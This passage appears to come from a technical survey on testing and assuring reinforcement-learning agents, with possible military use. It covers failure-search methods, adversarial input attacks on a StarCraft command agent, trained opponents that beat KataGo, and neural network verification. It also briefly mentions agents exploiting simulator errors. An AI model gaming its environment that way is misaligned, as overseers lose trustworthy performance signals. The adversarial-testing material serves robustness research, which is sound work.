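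Lin and colleagues obtained much worse results for fuzzing when they tested agents that failed in only 0.06 to 0.23 per cent of random runs. In a task about balancing a pole on a cart, MDPFuzz needed an average of 2,341 tests to find its first failure, while random testing needed 492. Much of this is due to the reward. Every successful pole-balancing episode earns exactly 500 points, so the score doesn't distinguish near-failures from comfortable successes. In a moon-landing task, many safe landings earned low rewards, which drew the search towards harmless regions.

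The two studies also measured failures differently. Mazouni and Gotlieb counted all the failures in a fixed number of tests, which favours a program that finds one failure and then produces many variations of it. Lin and colleagues counted the tests before the first failure. The first failure matters more to a team deciding whether an agent is ready, because one serious fault is enough to stop the release. But a team repairing an agent can use the variations to work out what triggers the fault.

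### Prior Random Testing

Lin and colleagues' own method, Prior Random Testing, uses the tester's knowledge of the task instead of the reward. Pole balancing is hardest when the cart starts near the edge of its track with the pole already leaning and moving, so testing begins there. The method then spreads tests evenly over the other starting conditions, because agents sometimes fail in easy ones.

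The program places each new test as far as possible from the nearest earlier one. Suppose a single setting runs from 0 to 1 and the program has already tried 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. A test at 1 would be 0.3 from its nearest neighbour, while a test at 0.5, midway between 0.3 and 0.7, would be only 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. The program therefore tries 1 first and 0.5 next. This rule favours extreme values because a test at the edge of the range has neighbours on only one side.

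Finding the emptiest spot is very hard when a scenario has many settings, so the program fixes them one at a time:

1. It finds the setting with the largest gap and picks a value there, with a little randomness.
2. It keeps only the earlier tests whose value for that setting is close to the new one. With 100 tests and two settings, that means roughly the nearest tenth.
3. It repeats both steps for the remaining settings, using the tests it has kept.
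4. If the tester expects the hardest cases in the middle of the range, it shifts the finished tests so that those at the edges land in the middle.

The table shows the average number of tests before the first failure, over 20 repetitions.

| Method | Pole balancing | Moon landing | Hill-climbing car | Walking humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Random Testing | 63 | 70 | 444 | 525 |
| Random testing | 492 | 533 | 2,177 | 1,261 |
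| MDPFuzz | 2,341 | 616 | 96 | 1,268 |
| CureFuzz, a newer fuzzer | 2,183 | 614 | 1,502 | 1,117 |

Prior Random Testing required 58 to 87 per cent less effort than random testing. Its only loss was to MDPFuzz, on the hill-climbing car task, where low rewards surrounded the failures and guided the fuzzer to them. MDPFuzz's figure of 96 appears to leave out 2,000 passing runs that it received before it started. On the humanoid task, Prior Random Testing's advantage over CureFuzz was not statistically significant.

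In the car example, Lin and colleagues expected the hardest start to be at rest near the bottom of the valley, at position −0.5, but the failures clustered around −0.3. The even spread of tests found them despite the wrong guess, with about a fifth of the runs that random testing needed.

The method is appealing for a brigade planner because experienced officers can name situations that ought to be hard, such as a late start, a damaged bridge or an enemy reserve close to the crossing. Their guesses are easy to include, and a bad guess wastes only some of the tests. The even spread is harder. Lin and colleagues' humanoid has 47 settings, and testing every combination of just two values per setting would take $2^{47}$ runs, or about 140 trillion. A battle has at least as many settings, so the officers would first have to choose a few that matter. The program also treats the settings as independent,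 so the testers would have to filter out impossible combinations, such as a unit that starts in the river.

### DreamTest

The surrogates in INDAGO and in Uesato and colleagues' work predict a test's result directly from its starting configuration. They don't use the steps in between, which the training log often records. *DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses those records to train a world model, so that it can play out a test without running the simulator or the agent.

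The model learns to predict five things at each step: the next observation, the reward, the agent's next action, whether the episode ends, and whether it ends in failure. Given a new configuration $c$, it generates $K$ imagined episodes, which differ because the model includes some randomness. It then computes a failure score:

$$s(c) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{t} S_{k,t-1}\,\hat d_{k,t}\,\hat y_{k,t}, \qquad S_{k,t} = \prod_{j \le t}\left(1 - \hat d_{k,j}\right)$$

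Here $\hat d_{k,t}$ is the predicted probability that imagined episode $k$ ends at step $t$, and $\hat y_{k,t}$ is the prediction that an episode ending there is a failure. $S_{k,t-1}$ is the probability that the episode reaches step $t$, with $S_{k,0}=1$. Each failure prediction therefore counts in proportion to the probability that the episode ends at that step.

For instance, suppose an imagined episode has ending probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 at its three steps, and failure predictions of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1. The chances of ending at each step are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.45, so the score is 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.045 = 0.225. The first prediction of 0.9 has limited influence because the episode will probably continue past that step. The score is useful for ranking configurations, but it is not a probability of failure because failed episodes were overrepresented in the model's training data.

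Xu and colleagues tested DreamTest on a parking agent, a humanoid that must stay upright, and DonkeyCar, a simulated car that steers from camera images. Each method proposed 50 configurations, which the researchers ran in the real simulator. They counted a failure only if its configuration did not match that of a failure in the training log. For each surrogate, they averaged ten separately trained models and tried up to three search methods.

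| Benchmark | DreamTest, best search | Best rival surrogate and search | Gain | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 14.5 | 11.2 | 29% | 0.019 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 17.6 | 22% | 0.10 |
| DonkeyCar | 12.2 | 6.8 | 79% | 0.005 |

The gain on the humanoid could be due to chance. The table also compares the best combination on each side, which the researchers could identify only after seeing the results. A team testing a new agent would not know which search to use. With genetic search, DreamTest found fewer new failures than a simpler surrogate on both parking (10.1 against 11.2) and DonkeyCar (3.8 against 6.7). When the program instead ranked 3,000 random configurations and ran the top 50, DreamTest came first on all three benchmarks, so ranking looks like the sensible default. Random testing, by comparison, found an average of 0.5 failures in 50 parking runs.

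In an ablation, the researchers removed parts of the system and measured how well its scores ranked failures above passes, where 1 is perfect. Removing the imagined episodes lowered the result on DonkeyCar from 0.393 to 0.177 but barely changed it on the humanoid. Whether the humanoid falls depends largely on its starting posture, while whether the car fails depends on how it handles one bend after another. A five-hour battle is much more like the drive, which is a reason to expect imagined episodes to help with a planner. But errors in the model's predictions accumulate over an episode, and the Army agent's battles lasted 300 decisions.

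The value of any surrogate depends on the speed of the simulator. Scoring one configuration with all ten DreamTest models takes about 10 milliseconds. At OpSim's quoted speed, a complete battle takes about 11 milliseconds, so predicting the result instead of running the battle would save testers almost no time. With a detailed simulator that needs 30 seconds a run, the surrogate could screen about 3,000 scenarios in the time it takes to run one battle.

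### Out-of-date labels and repeated failures

A training log records how the agent performed at the time, but the agent keeps learning, so it may later pass configurations that it failed early on. Xu and colleagues checked this by rerunning the fully trained parking agent on 4,547 logged configurations. The result changed for 91 (2 per cent), with 71 failures becoming passes and 20 passes becoming failures.

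Two per cent is a large change here because failures were rare. At the log's failure rate of 2.6 per cent, this group would contain about 118 recorded failures, around 60 per cent of which were out of date. The finished agent's true failure rate was 1.4 per cent. Labels also changed for about 8 per cent of the humanoid configurations and 10 per cent of the DonkeyCar configurations, where the failure rate rose from 11.5 to 12.8 per cent. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because a borderline configuration can pass on one run and fail on the next.

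Earlier evaluations had treated the labels from training as correct. However, a list of defeats from training includes many faults that the final network no longer has and omits some that it still has. An assurance team can, with little effort, rerun every recorded failure on the final network before reporting it.

Searches that start from recorded failures have a related weakness, because they can find the same failures again. With genetic search on DonkeyCar, an average of 36.8 of DreamTest's 50 proposals made the car crash, but 33 of those were exact copies of failures already in the log. Xu and colleagues point out that earlier studies counted such repeats, so INDAGO's reported 50 per cent advantage may include some.

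DreamTest's evaluation treated two configurations as different if any setting differed after rounding to four decimal places, so two almost identical roads could count as two failures. The researchers therefore grouped the failed episodes by what happened in them, such as the path a car took before it crashed, to see how many kinds of failure each method had found. They repeated the grouping with every number of groups from 2 to 40, because any single number could favour one method. On parking and the humanoid, DreamTest with ranking covered the most groups for almost every number tried. On DonkeyCar, several other methods covered more when the groups were few and broad.

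Search methods that concentrate on regions where failures are already known can miss other regions entirely. Lin and colleagues tested one such method on a pole-balancing task. It found many failures but none in a separate region near the left end of the track, and they judged that more tests would probably not have helped. Testers of a brigade planner could group failures by the rule the agent broke, the phase of the battle and the units involved, because forty defeats at the same river crossing may need only one repair, while a single defeat of another kind may deserve more attention than all forty.

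### Estimating how often failures occur

A search for failures targets dangerous runs, so finding 12 failures in 50 runs does not show that the agent fails 24 per cent of the time. The count depends on the search method as well as the agent, and a better search would find more failures in the same agent.

Importance sampling can correct for this if the testers know how likely they were to pick each scenario. It is the same weighting that researchers use to evaluate treatment policies from hospital records, applied here to starting situations:

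$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p_X(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, c_i$$

Here $p_X(x_i)$ is the probability of scenario $x_i$ in the scenario distribution, $q(x_i)$ is the probability with which the testers picked it, and $c_i$ is 1 if the agent failed and 0 if it passed.

Suppose night crossings make up 1 per cent of the scenario distribution, but testers devote half of 1,000 runs to them. Each night run then has a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and each of the other runs has a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. If the agent fails 100 of the night runs and none of the others, the raw failure rate is 10 per cent, but the weighted estimate is 100 × 0.02/1,000, or 0.2 per cent. This is correct because the agent fails a fifth of the night crossings, which are 1 per cent of all scenarios. A single failure among the other runs would add 1.98/1,000 and almost double the estimate. Running too few tests on a group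 of scenarios therefore makes the estimate unstable, and if testers leave a group out altogether, they can't detect any failures in it.

Uesato and colleagues used their failure predictor to choose $q$. They drew scenarios from the normal distribution and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted chance of failure, which would give the least noisy estimate if the predictions were exact. Errors in the predictor make the estimate noisier but do not bias it, as long as every scenario in which the agent could fail has some chance of being kept. To come within a factor of three of the true failure rate 95 per cent of the time, the method needed 15,000 humanoid episodes instead of 510,000, and 750 driving episodes instead of 11,000.

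The runs that DreamTest or a fuzzer proposes cannot go directly into this formula. Ranking 3,000 configurations and running the top 50 gives low-scoring scenarios almost no chance of selection, and a search that keeps adjusting old failures has no simple selection probability. A team that wants both a list of faults and a failure rate should search first, repair what it finds, and then sample the final network with known probabilities. Uesato and colleagues suggest guarding against a bad predictor by running ordinary random tests alongside the weighted ones and using the random estimate if the random tests find several failures. This at most doubles the number of runs.

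A reliable estimate also helps developers choose which agent to use. Uesato and colleagues compared 50 versions of the humanoid, saved at different points in training. Of these, 36 never failed during random testing that ran longer than the original training, so the researchers had no basis for choosing among them. With the weighted method, they quickly identified the weaker versions and chose one that was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

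## Testing with corrupted inputs and hostile opponents

The failure rates in the previous section depend on the assumption that scenarios arrive at random from a fixed distribution. An enemy, however, looks for conditions in which the agent does badly and tries to create them. Goodman and colleagues give the example of a wargame in which a lucky missile sinks Blue's only aircraft carrier, perhaps in 2 to 5 per cent of runs. An event that rare hardly changes Blue's average score, but an enemy who works out what made the hit possible can try to recreate those conditions in every battle.

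Average scores can also rank agents in the wrong order. Suppose a test opponent in rock-paper-scissors plays scissors half the time, and rock and paper a quarter of the time each. An agent that always plays rock wins half its games and loses a quarter, averaging +0.25, while an agent that picks at random averages zero. But an opponent who notices that the first agent always plays rock will play paper and win every time, while no opponent can beat the random one on average. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point about games with hidden information, where tests against fixed opponents can favour agents that exploit those opponents' flaws but are easy to exploit themselves.

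### Two worst-case tests

A corrupted-input test changes what the agent observes. At each step $t$, the attacker may add a disturbance $\delta_t$ to the observation $o_t$, as long as no single value changes by more than a budget $\varepsilon$. The agent's worst-case return is

$$J_{\text{obs}}(\pi,\varepsilon) = \min_{\|\delta_t\|_\infty \le \varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid o_t + \delta_t)$$

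The real units stay where they are, and only the agent's information about them is wrong. An enemy could cause this by tampering with sensors or the network that carries reports.

A hostile-opponent test leaves the observations alone and changes the other side. Testers freeze the policy $\pi$ and train an opponent $\nu$ to beat it:

$$J_{\text{opp}}(\pi) = \min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,\nu}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

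The opponent can make any move the rules allow and can react throughout the episode, whereas a search over starting situations changes only how the episode begins. In a game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an agent's exploitability is the gap between its return against a worst-case opponent and the return the best possible policy could guarantee. In the example above, exploitability is 1 for the agent that always plays rock and 0 for the random agent.

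Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games. *NashPG* (2025) calculates it exactly for simplified versions of poker, and for larger games trains a new opponent from scratch against the fixed policy. The agent's return under any particular attack is at or above its true minimum. A successful attack therefore proves that the agent has a weakness, but if an attack fails, a stronger one might still work.

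### The attack on a command agent

*Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents for Command and Control*, by researchers at Purdue University and the Army Research Laboratory, describes a corrupted-input test of an agent that commands the Blue force in two StarCraft II scenarios. Blue attacks in Tiger Claw, while in the other scenario, set around the Army's National Training Center, Blue defends Fort Irwin against a Red force trying to destroy it. The agent receives a 256-by-256-pixel map image and 287 numbers describing units and scores. It tells each of five groups of units either to do nothing or to attack towards one of nine areas.

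The researchers trained agents with PPO and with A3C, an actor-critic method in which many copies of the agent learn in parallel. The attack used the network's gradients, which measure how its output responds to each input, to find small input changes that made the agent's preferred action less likely. They ran 100 episodes in each condition.

In most cases the median reward fell steeply even at $\varepsilon$ of 0.05 or 0.08, though results varied widely between episodes. Larger changes did more damage, but each further increase added less. The researchers judged 0.1 the best compromise between doing damage and avoiding detection. At that level, the PPO agent's aviation in Tiger Claw finished with 2 per cent of its health, while Red's aviation kept 77 per cent. Blue needs its aircraft to win that scenario. Some Blue units moved back and forth around one spot, and others headed for areas with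 no enemy in them.

The defending agent failed differently. It normally pursued the Red force, but under attack it retreated to the bottom of the map. Blue's casualties rose only slightly because its units did little fighting, so a test oracle that counted only friendly losses would have missed most of the attack's effect.

The A3C agent in Tiger Claw resisted even large disturbances, but it received much less reward than the PPO agent when nobody interfered. To test whether the algorithm explained this resistance, the researchers trained a PPO agent for only 1 million steps instead of 40 million, until it received about as much reward as the A3C agent. This PPO agent resisted the attack similarly. Both weaker agents gave nearly the same output for similar inputs, so small changes rarely altered their actions.

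Testers should look at both the reward an agent earns under attack and the proportion of its normal reward that it keeps, because an agent that ignored its observations would lose nothing when they were corrupted but would be useless. An agent whose reward falls from 100 to 60 keeps a smaller proportion than one whose reward falls from 30 to 27, but it still earns more than twice as much.

The study assumes an attacker who can alter the observations and has full access to the network. The results probably overstate the danger from an enemy who cannot steal or reconstruct the network. They may understate the danger from one who can, because the researchers chose a fast method over more powerful ones, the method treated each decision separately, and Red followed a fixed script and never deliberately exploited the confusion. Full access is still a sensible assumption for evaluators, who have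 the network anyway and cannot be sure that an enemy will never get it.

For every agent except the weak A3C agent, small disturbances did most of their damage through the map image, and changing only the 287 numbers had a minor effect. This offers little reassurance about the Army's later OpSim agent, which receives only numbers. The StarCraft agents still had an accurate map when their numbers were wrong, whereas the OpSim agent would have no other input to rely on.

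### Random errors and well-timed ones

Testers can also corrupt reports at random, which requires no access to the network. In *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari and Cerutti (2023) studied agents that move to the next stage of a task when they detect a particular event. They used two small grid worlds. In one, the agent presses a button and then looks for a cookie that appears in one of two rooms. In the other, symbols at the start show which object to collect. They trained ten agents per task on error-free reports, then removed or replaced an event in a set proportion of reports.

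| Reports altered | Success, cookie task | Success, symbol task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 98.3% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 84.2% | 99.3% |
| 30% | 61.4% | 96.6% |
| 50% | 45.2% | 92.9% |

All failures in the symbol task came from collecting the wrong object. If an error changes the first report of the symbols, the agent adopts the wrong goal, and accurate reports afterwards do not correct it. Random errors seldom affect that first report, but an enemy who knew when it came would need to alter only that one. The success rate of 96.6 per cent, which makes this task look much safer, is therefore little guide to how the agent would do against deliberate deception. A military planner might have a similar weak point when it first receives the location of its objective.

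### Go programs and their trained opponents

The best evidence on hostile opponents comes from the board game Go, in which players surround territory and capture groups of stones. KataGo, the strongest freely available Go program, learned by playing against itself. It combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, and more search normally makes it stronger.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a frozen copy of KataGo. The opponents had to play by the rules, and the researchers could query KataGo's network but did not use its weights. The first opponent won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the opponent was ahead under the computer scoring rules. A hand-written restriction on passing stopped this attack completely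 but made KataGo slightly weaker, with the restricted version winning about 46 per cent of games against the original.

Wang and colleagues then trained an opponent against the restricted version. The opponent learned to lure KataGo into building a ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. The table shows how often this "cyclic" attack beat the original version.

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Opponent's win rate | Games |
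|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million positions takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, so extra search is not a practical defence. Training the hostile opponent took about 14 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo.

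The opponent is a poor Go player that loses to amateurs. During its games, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring of stones, often until the move before. Anyone relying on that estimate would have had almost no warning.

A Go expert on the research team learned the strategy from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server more than 90 per cent of the time. The expert won even after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a professional would almost never lose. Other players have since used cyclic attacks against several other leading programs. An enemy may therefore be able to develop an attack on one system and use it on another it has never had access to.

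Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws. Years of use without trouble are weak evidence of safety if the users weren't trying to make the system fail.

### What the defences achieved

KataGo's developer responded with a form of adversarial training, in which an agent practises against attacks. The developer started a small share of the program's training games, at first 0.08 per cent, from cyclic positions. The retrained program learned to beat the original attacker, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began winning again.

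*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. One alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, with the defender playing 18 per cent of its training games against the latest attacker. The other replaced KataGo's type of network with a vision transformer. KataGo's network processes the board through local patterns, and the change was made in case this had caused the weakness. The first row of the table comes from Wang and colleagues and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

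| Defended program | New attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
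| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences helped. Against the December 2023 version, the cyclic attacker's win rate fell to 27 per cent when KataGo searched 65,536 positions, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Attackers also generally needed more computation than before. But every defended program still lost to a new attacker, and nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the ring. Human players find the variations about equally easy to handle.

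In a comment on *Beyond the Board Exploring AI Robustness Through Go*, KataGo's developer says the weakness persists because rings of stones seldom occur when the program plays itself and can differ in size, shape and surroundings in an enormous number of ways. Each trained attacker probably stops searching after it finds one or two of the flaws. The "gift" attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, depends on a rule about repeated positions that almost never affects a game. When the developer changed the rule, the network's predictions in those positions stayed the same.

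In August 2026, the former world Go champion Ke Jie told viewers of a live stream that people could still beat the best programs by playing deliberately chaotic moves, even after giving them nine handicap stones. His remark appears in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). It is weaker evidence than recorded games, but it fits the earlier results.

A human victory a month earlier is better documented but less relevant. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one. Shin had a two-stone head start, worth about 17 points, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (羊城晚报, 2026) describes a simplifying opening and a precise endgame in the second game, which is ordinary strong play rather than a trick.

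### Other defences and their cost

Developers can build the worst case into training with a robust objective, which rewards a mixture of normal and worst-case performance:

$$\max_\pi \; (1-\lambda)\,J(\pi) + \lambda\,J_{\text{obs}}(\pi,\varepsilon)$$

Here $J(\pi)$ is the ordinary expected return and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the worst case counts. Suppose Red's artillery covers one of two river crossings, and an enemy can falsify the report of which one. A plan that trusts the report scores 10 if it is true and 2 if it is false. A cautious plan that scouts both crossings scores 7 either way, so it is better on average only if more than 37.5 per cent of reports are false. But an enemy who knows that the agent trusts reports has a strong incentive to falsify them, so the past frequency of false reports is a poor guide.

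Go should be an easier case. Tseng and colleagues point out that it has no fundamental conflict between ordinary and worst-case performance, since a perfect player would be good at both. Even so, one of their defences, a vision transformer, was slower to train and weaker than KataGo's usual network for the same amount of search. It had to search about 32,768 positions per move to match top human players, whereas Tseng and colleagues put KataGo's threshold for superhuman play at 64 positions.

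Agents can also be trained against a varied population of opponents. In *Reinforcement Learning: From Algorithms To Foundation Models* (2026), agents trained this way were mostly harder to exploit than an agent trained as a single player. But a newly trained PPO opponent eventually won more than half its games against each of them.

A certified bound is a proof that no disturbance within $\varepsilon$ can change the agent's action or push its return below a stated level. Unlike the other defences, it covers attacks within that limit that nobody has tried. However, training for a large certified $\varepsilon$ can make an agent less responsive to real differences. The proof also doesn't cover larger disturbances, and an enemy who moves a real tank company to the other side of a valley may change the observations by far more than $\varepsilon$. The Army and Purdue researchers leave certified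 robustness for their StarCraft command agent to future work. The next section explains how researchers compute certified bounds.

### What surviving an attack shows

A low win rate for one attacker can give a false impression of safety, because it does not measure how well a new attacker would do. The retrained KataGo of May 2023 won all 50 games against the original cyclic attacker while searching only 32 positions per move. By the usual statistics, this put the attacker's true win rate below 6 per cent. After the attacker was trained further, it won 47 per cent of 400 games against the same network, even though KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move.

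Different attackers can also produce very different results against the same agent. The separately trained attacker in the table above won only 4 per cent of games when the nine-round defender searched 4,096 positions, and more training stopped helping. An evaluator with no other attacker might have approved the defender at that setting. But the final attacker from the nine rounds won 42 per cent of games even when the defender searched 65,536 positions, so the first attacker's results had levelled off because of limits in its own training and understated the defender's weakness.

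*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) tested Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, by training opponents against saved versions of it. The opponents earned about 1 point per round against an early version and less against later ones. The decline probably means that Solly became harder to exploit, but it could also mean that this type of opponent was too weak to find Solly's remaining flaws.

Evaluators can still make a useful claim if they state how hard they tried to beat the agent. Tseng and colleagues propose asking whether an agent makes losing blunders that a person would avoid, how much computation an attacker needs to beat it, and whether extra thinking time helps it overcome its weaknesses. Evaluators might report that five new attackers, each trained with a tenth of the computation used to train the agent, won no more than 3 per cent of games. They should also state what access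 the attackers had and whether the attackers were still improving when training stopped. The developers must finish the defence before this test begins, because an attacker trained against an earlier version may miss weaknesses in the new one.

### A hostile Red for a brigade planner

Testers could replace Red's single script in Tiger Claw with a force trained to beat the finished Blue agent. Keeping Blue fixed during this training avoids the difficulty that Park and colleagues had when they let both sides learn at once. Training several Red forces from different starting points would make them less likely to all settle on the same flaw. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, an addition that takes less computation because it searches for a varied set of hostile game settings without training an opponent.

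Someone has to check that Red's victories would make sense in a real war. A trained Red may exploit errors in the simulator, as Blue's agent did when it drove armour across impassable ground. It may also risk everything near the end of an episode because nothing afterwards counts. Goodman and colleagues call this the "last turn effect" and consider AI agents especially prone to it.

Testers need to choose the opponent's reward carefully when the two sides' interests are not exactly opposed. In *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), an adversary in a shared task was rewarded only for harming its partner. It refused to collect any coins, so every agent tested scored zero and the test revealed nothing about the agents. In a cooking game, an adversary restricted to rational play found a real weakness in an agent, which assumed that its partner would always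 move around it clockwise. A Red force rewarded only for Blue's losses might sacrifice its whole army, so its reward should include the losses and objectives that matter to a real enemy.

Officers could then watch recordings of Red's best victories and try to repeat them by hand, as the Go expert did. If they succeed, an enemy may be able to exploit the same weakness without training an opponent or stealing the network.

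## Formal verification of learned policies

An agent that has passed every test and withstood every attack tried on it can still fail later. Formal verification can prove that a stated property holds for every input in a defined set, including inputs no tester would think to try. If the property is false, the verifier can often produce a counterexample, a specific input that violates it, which developers can replay and study.

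### Single decisions and whole episodes

The simplest properties concern one decision. Suppose an agent prefers action $a$ when it receives observation $o$, and $f_a$ is the score its network gives to that action. An attacker who can change each observed value by at most $\varepsilon$ cannot change the decision if

$$f_a(o+\delta) - f_b(o+\delta) > 0 \quad \text{for every other action } b \text{ and every } \|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

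Proving this certifies a bound for that decision. The proof depends only on the network and the set of inputs, so simulator errors cannot affect it.

Other properties concern a whole episode, such as "Blue's artillery never fires into the protected area during the battle". Proving them also requires a model of how the environment responds, because the situation at step 200 depends on the previous 199 decisions.

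Proofs about single decisions can sometimes cover one particular episode. Suppose an agent has no memory of earlier observations, and a battle is replayed with the same chance events. If a verifier certifies the agent's choice at every step, an attacker within the budget cannot change the first action, so the second situation stays the same, and so on to the end. The guarantee no longer holds if the chance events differ, because the agent then receives observations that nobody has certified.

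### Interval analysis by hand

Suppose a very small network chooses between "hold" and "engage" using one sensor reading, $x$, which lies somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. It has two hidden units, each of which applies ReLU, a function that returns its input if positive and zero otherwise:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x - 0.5), \qquad d = h_1 - h_2 - 0.35$$

Here $d$ is the score for "hold" minus the score for "engage", so the agent holds whenever $d$ is positive. Interval analysis carries the whole range of $x$ through the network, one operation at a time.

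| Range of $x$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | Bounds on $d$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | −0.05 to 0.25 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.05 to 0.15 |
| 0.5 to 0.6 | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.05 to 0.25 |

The bounds in the first row include negative values, so they do not prove that the agent always holds. The lower bound combines the smallest $h_1$ with the largest $h_2$, which would require $x$ to be 0.4 and 0.6 at once. Splitting the range at 0.5, where the second unit switches on, tightens the bounds enough to show that $d$ is at least 0.05 in both halves. The agent therefore holds for every reading in the range.

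Branch-and-bound verifiers automate this procedure:

1. Calculate bounds on the property over the whole input set.
2. If the bounds prove the property, stop. If a trial input breaks it, stop and return that input as a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and repeat the procedure on each part. The split can divide an input's range or separate the cases where a particular ReLU unit is on and off.

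Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits. Between 0.4 and 0.6, $h_2$ never rises above the straight line $0.5(x-0.4)$, which joins its values at the two ends. Therefore $d \ge x - 0.5(x-0.4) - 0.35 = 0.5x - 0.15$, which is at least 0.05 on this range. This linear bound proves the property without any splitting because it preserves the dependence of both units on the same $x$.

Splitting every unit would eventually give an exact answer for any ReLU network, but 300 units have $2^{300}$ on-off combinations, or about $2 \times 10^{90}$. Verifiers succeed when their bounds determine whether most units are on or off without a split. No known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case.

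### Collision-avoidance networks and the 2026 competition

The field's standard early test was ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Its 45 neural networks, each with 300 ReLU units, take five numbers describing two aircraft and choose one of five turn advisories. In 2017, researchers published ten properties to verify for these networks. For example, a network must not output "clear of conflict" while another aircraft is straight ahead and closing. Some of the original verification runs took days, and others never finished.

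By 2026, three tools could settle all 186 combinations of network and property within 116 seconds each (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). They proved the property in 139 cases and found counterexamples in the other 47.

The competition's main track grew from 16 benchmarks in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*) to 24 in 2026. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch-and-bound on graphics processors. It solved 3,164 of the 3,373 main-track problems (94 per cent), meaning it found a proof or a counterexample within the time limit. The table compares it with PyRAT, which came third.

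| Benchmark | Network parameters | Inputs | Problems | α,β-CROWN solved | PyRAT solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 100% | 10% |
| Safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 100% | 92% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 100% | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 62% | 35% |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 89% | 55% |
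| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 | 100% | 83% |

Network size alone is a poor guide to difficulty. The winner solved every problem for the largest network in the table, while PyRAT failed to solve nine in ten problems for the smallest. The image problems allow limited changes to one picture, in some cases to only a single pixel. The quadrotor problems cover a region of flight conditions, and the network includes the aircraft's motion as well as its controller.

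The 94 per cent result shows that developers can now check single-decision properties of fairly large networks if the input set is small enough. The figure is not the chance that a tool could verify a new military policy, because entrants voted on which benchmarks to include and chose their tools' settings, and some benchmarks leave out problems that were too easy.

Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect result or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof may go unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT may be better at this type of network, or some of its proofs may be wrong. It had ten penalised answers on other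 benchmarks, and the transformer benchmark contains few false properties that could expose a faulty proof.

The organisers eventually want tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check. Until then, an assurance team would be wise to run two independently written verifiers. Verifiers may be getting easier to write, since two researchers built Vibecheck in two months with the AI programming tool Claude Code, and it came second in the competition with no recorded errors.

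### Following an episode step by step

Closed-loop reachability analysis starts with a set of initial states, a policy and equations for the environment. At each step, it calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system could have reached. If none of these sets overlaps an unsafe region, the safety property holds for the whole period. If one does, the agent may be unsafe, or the calculated set may include unsafe states the system can't reach.

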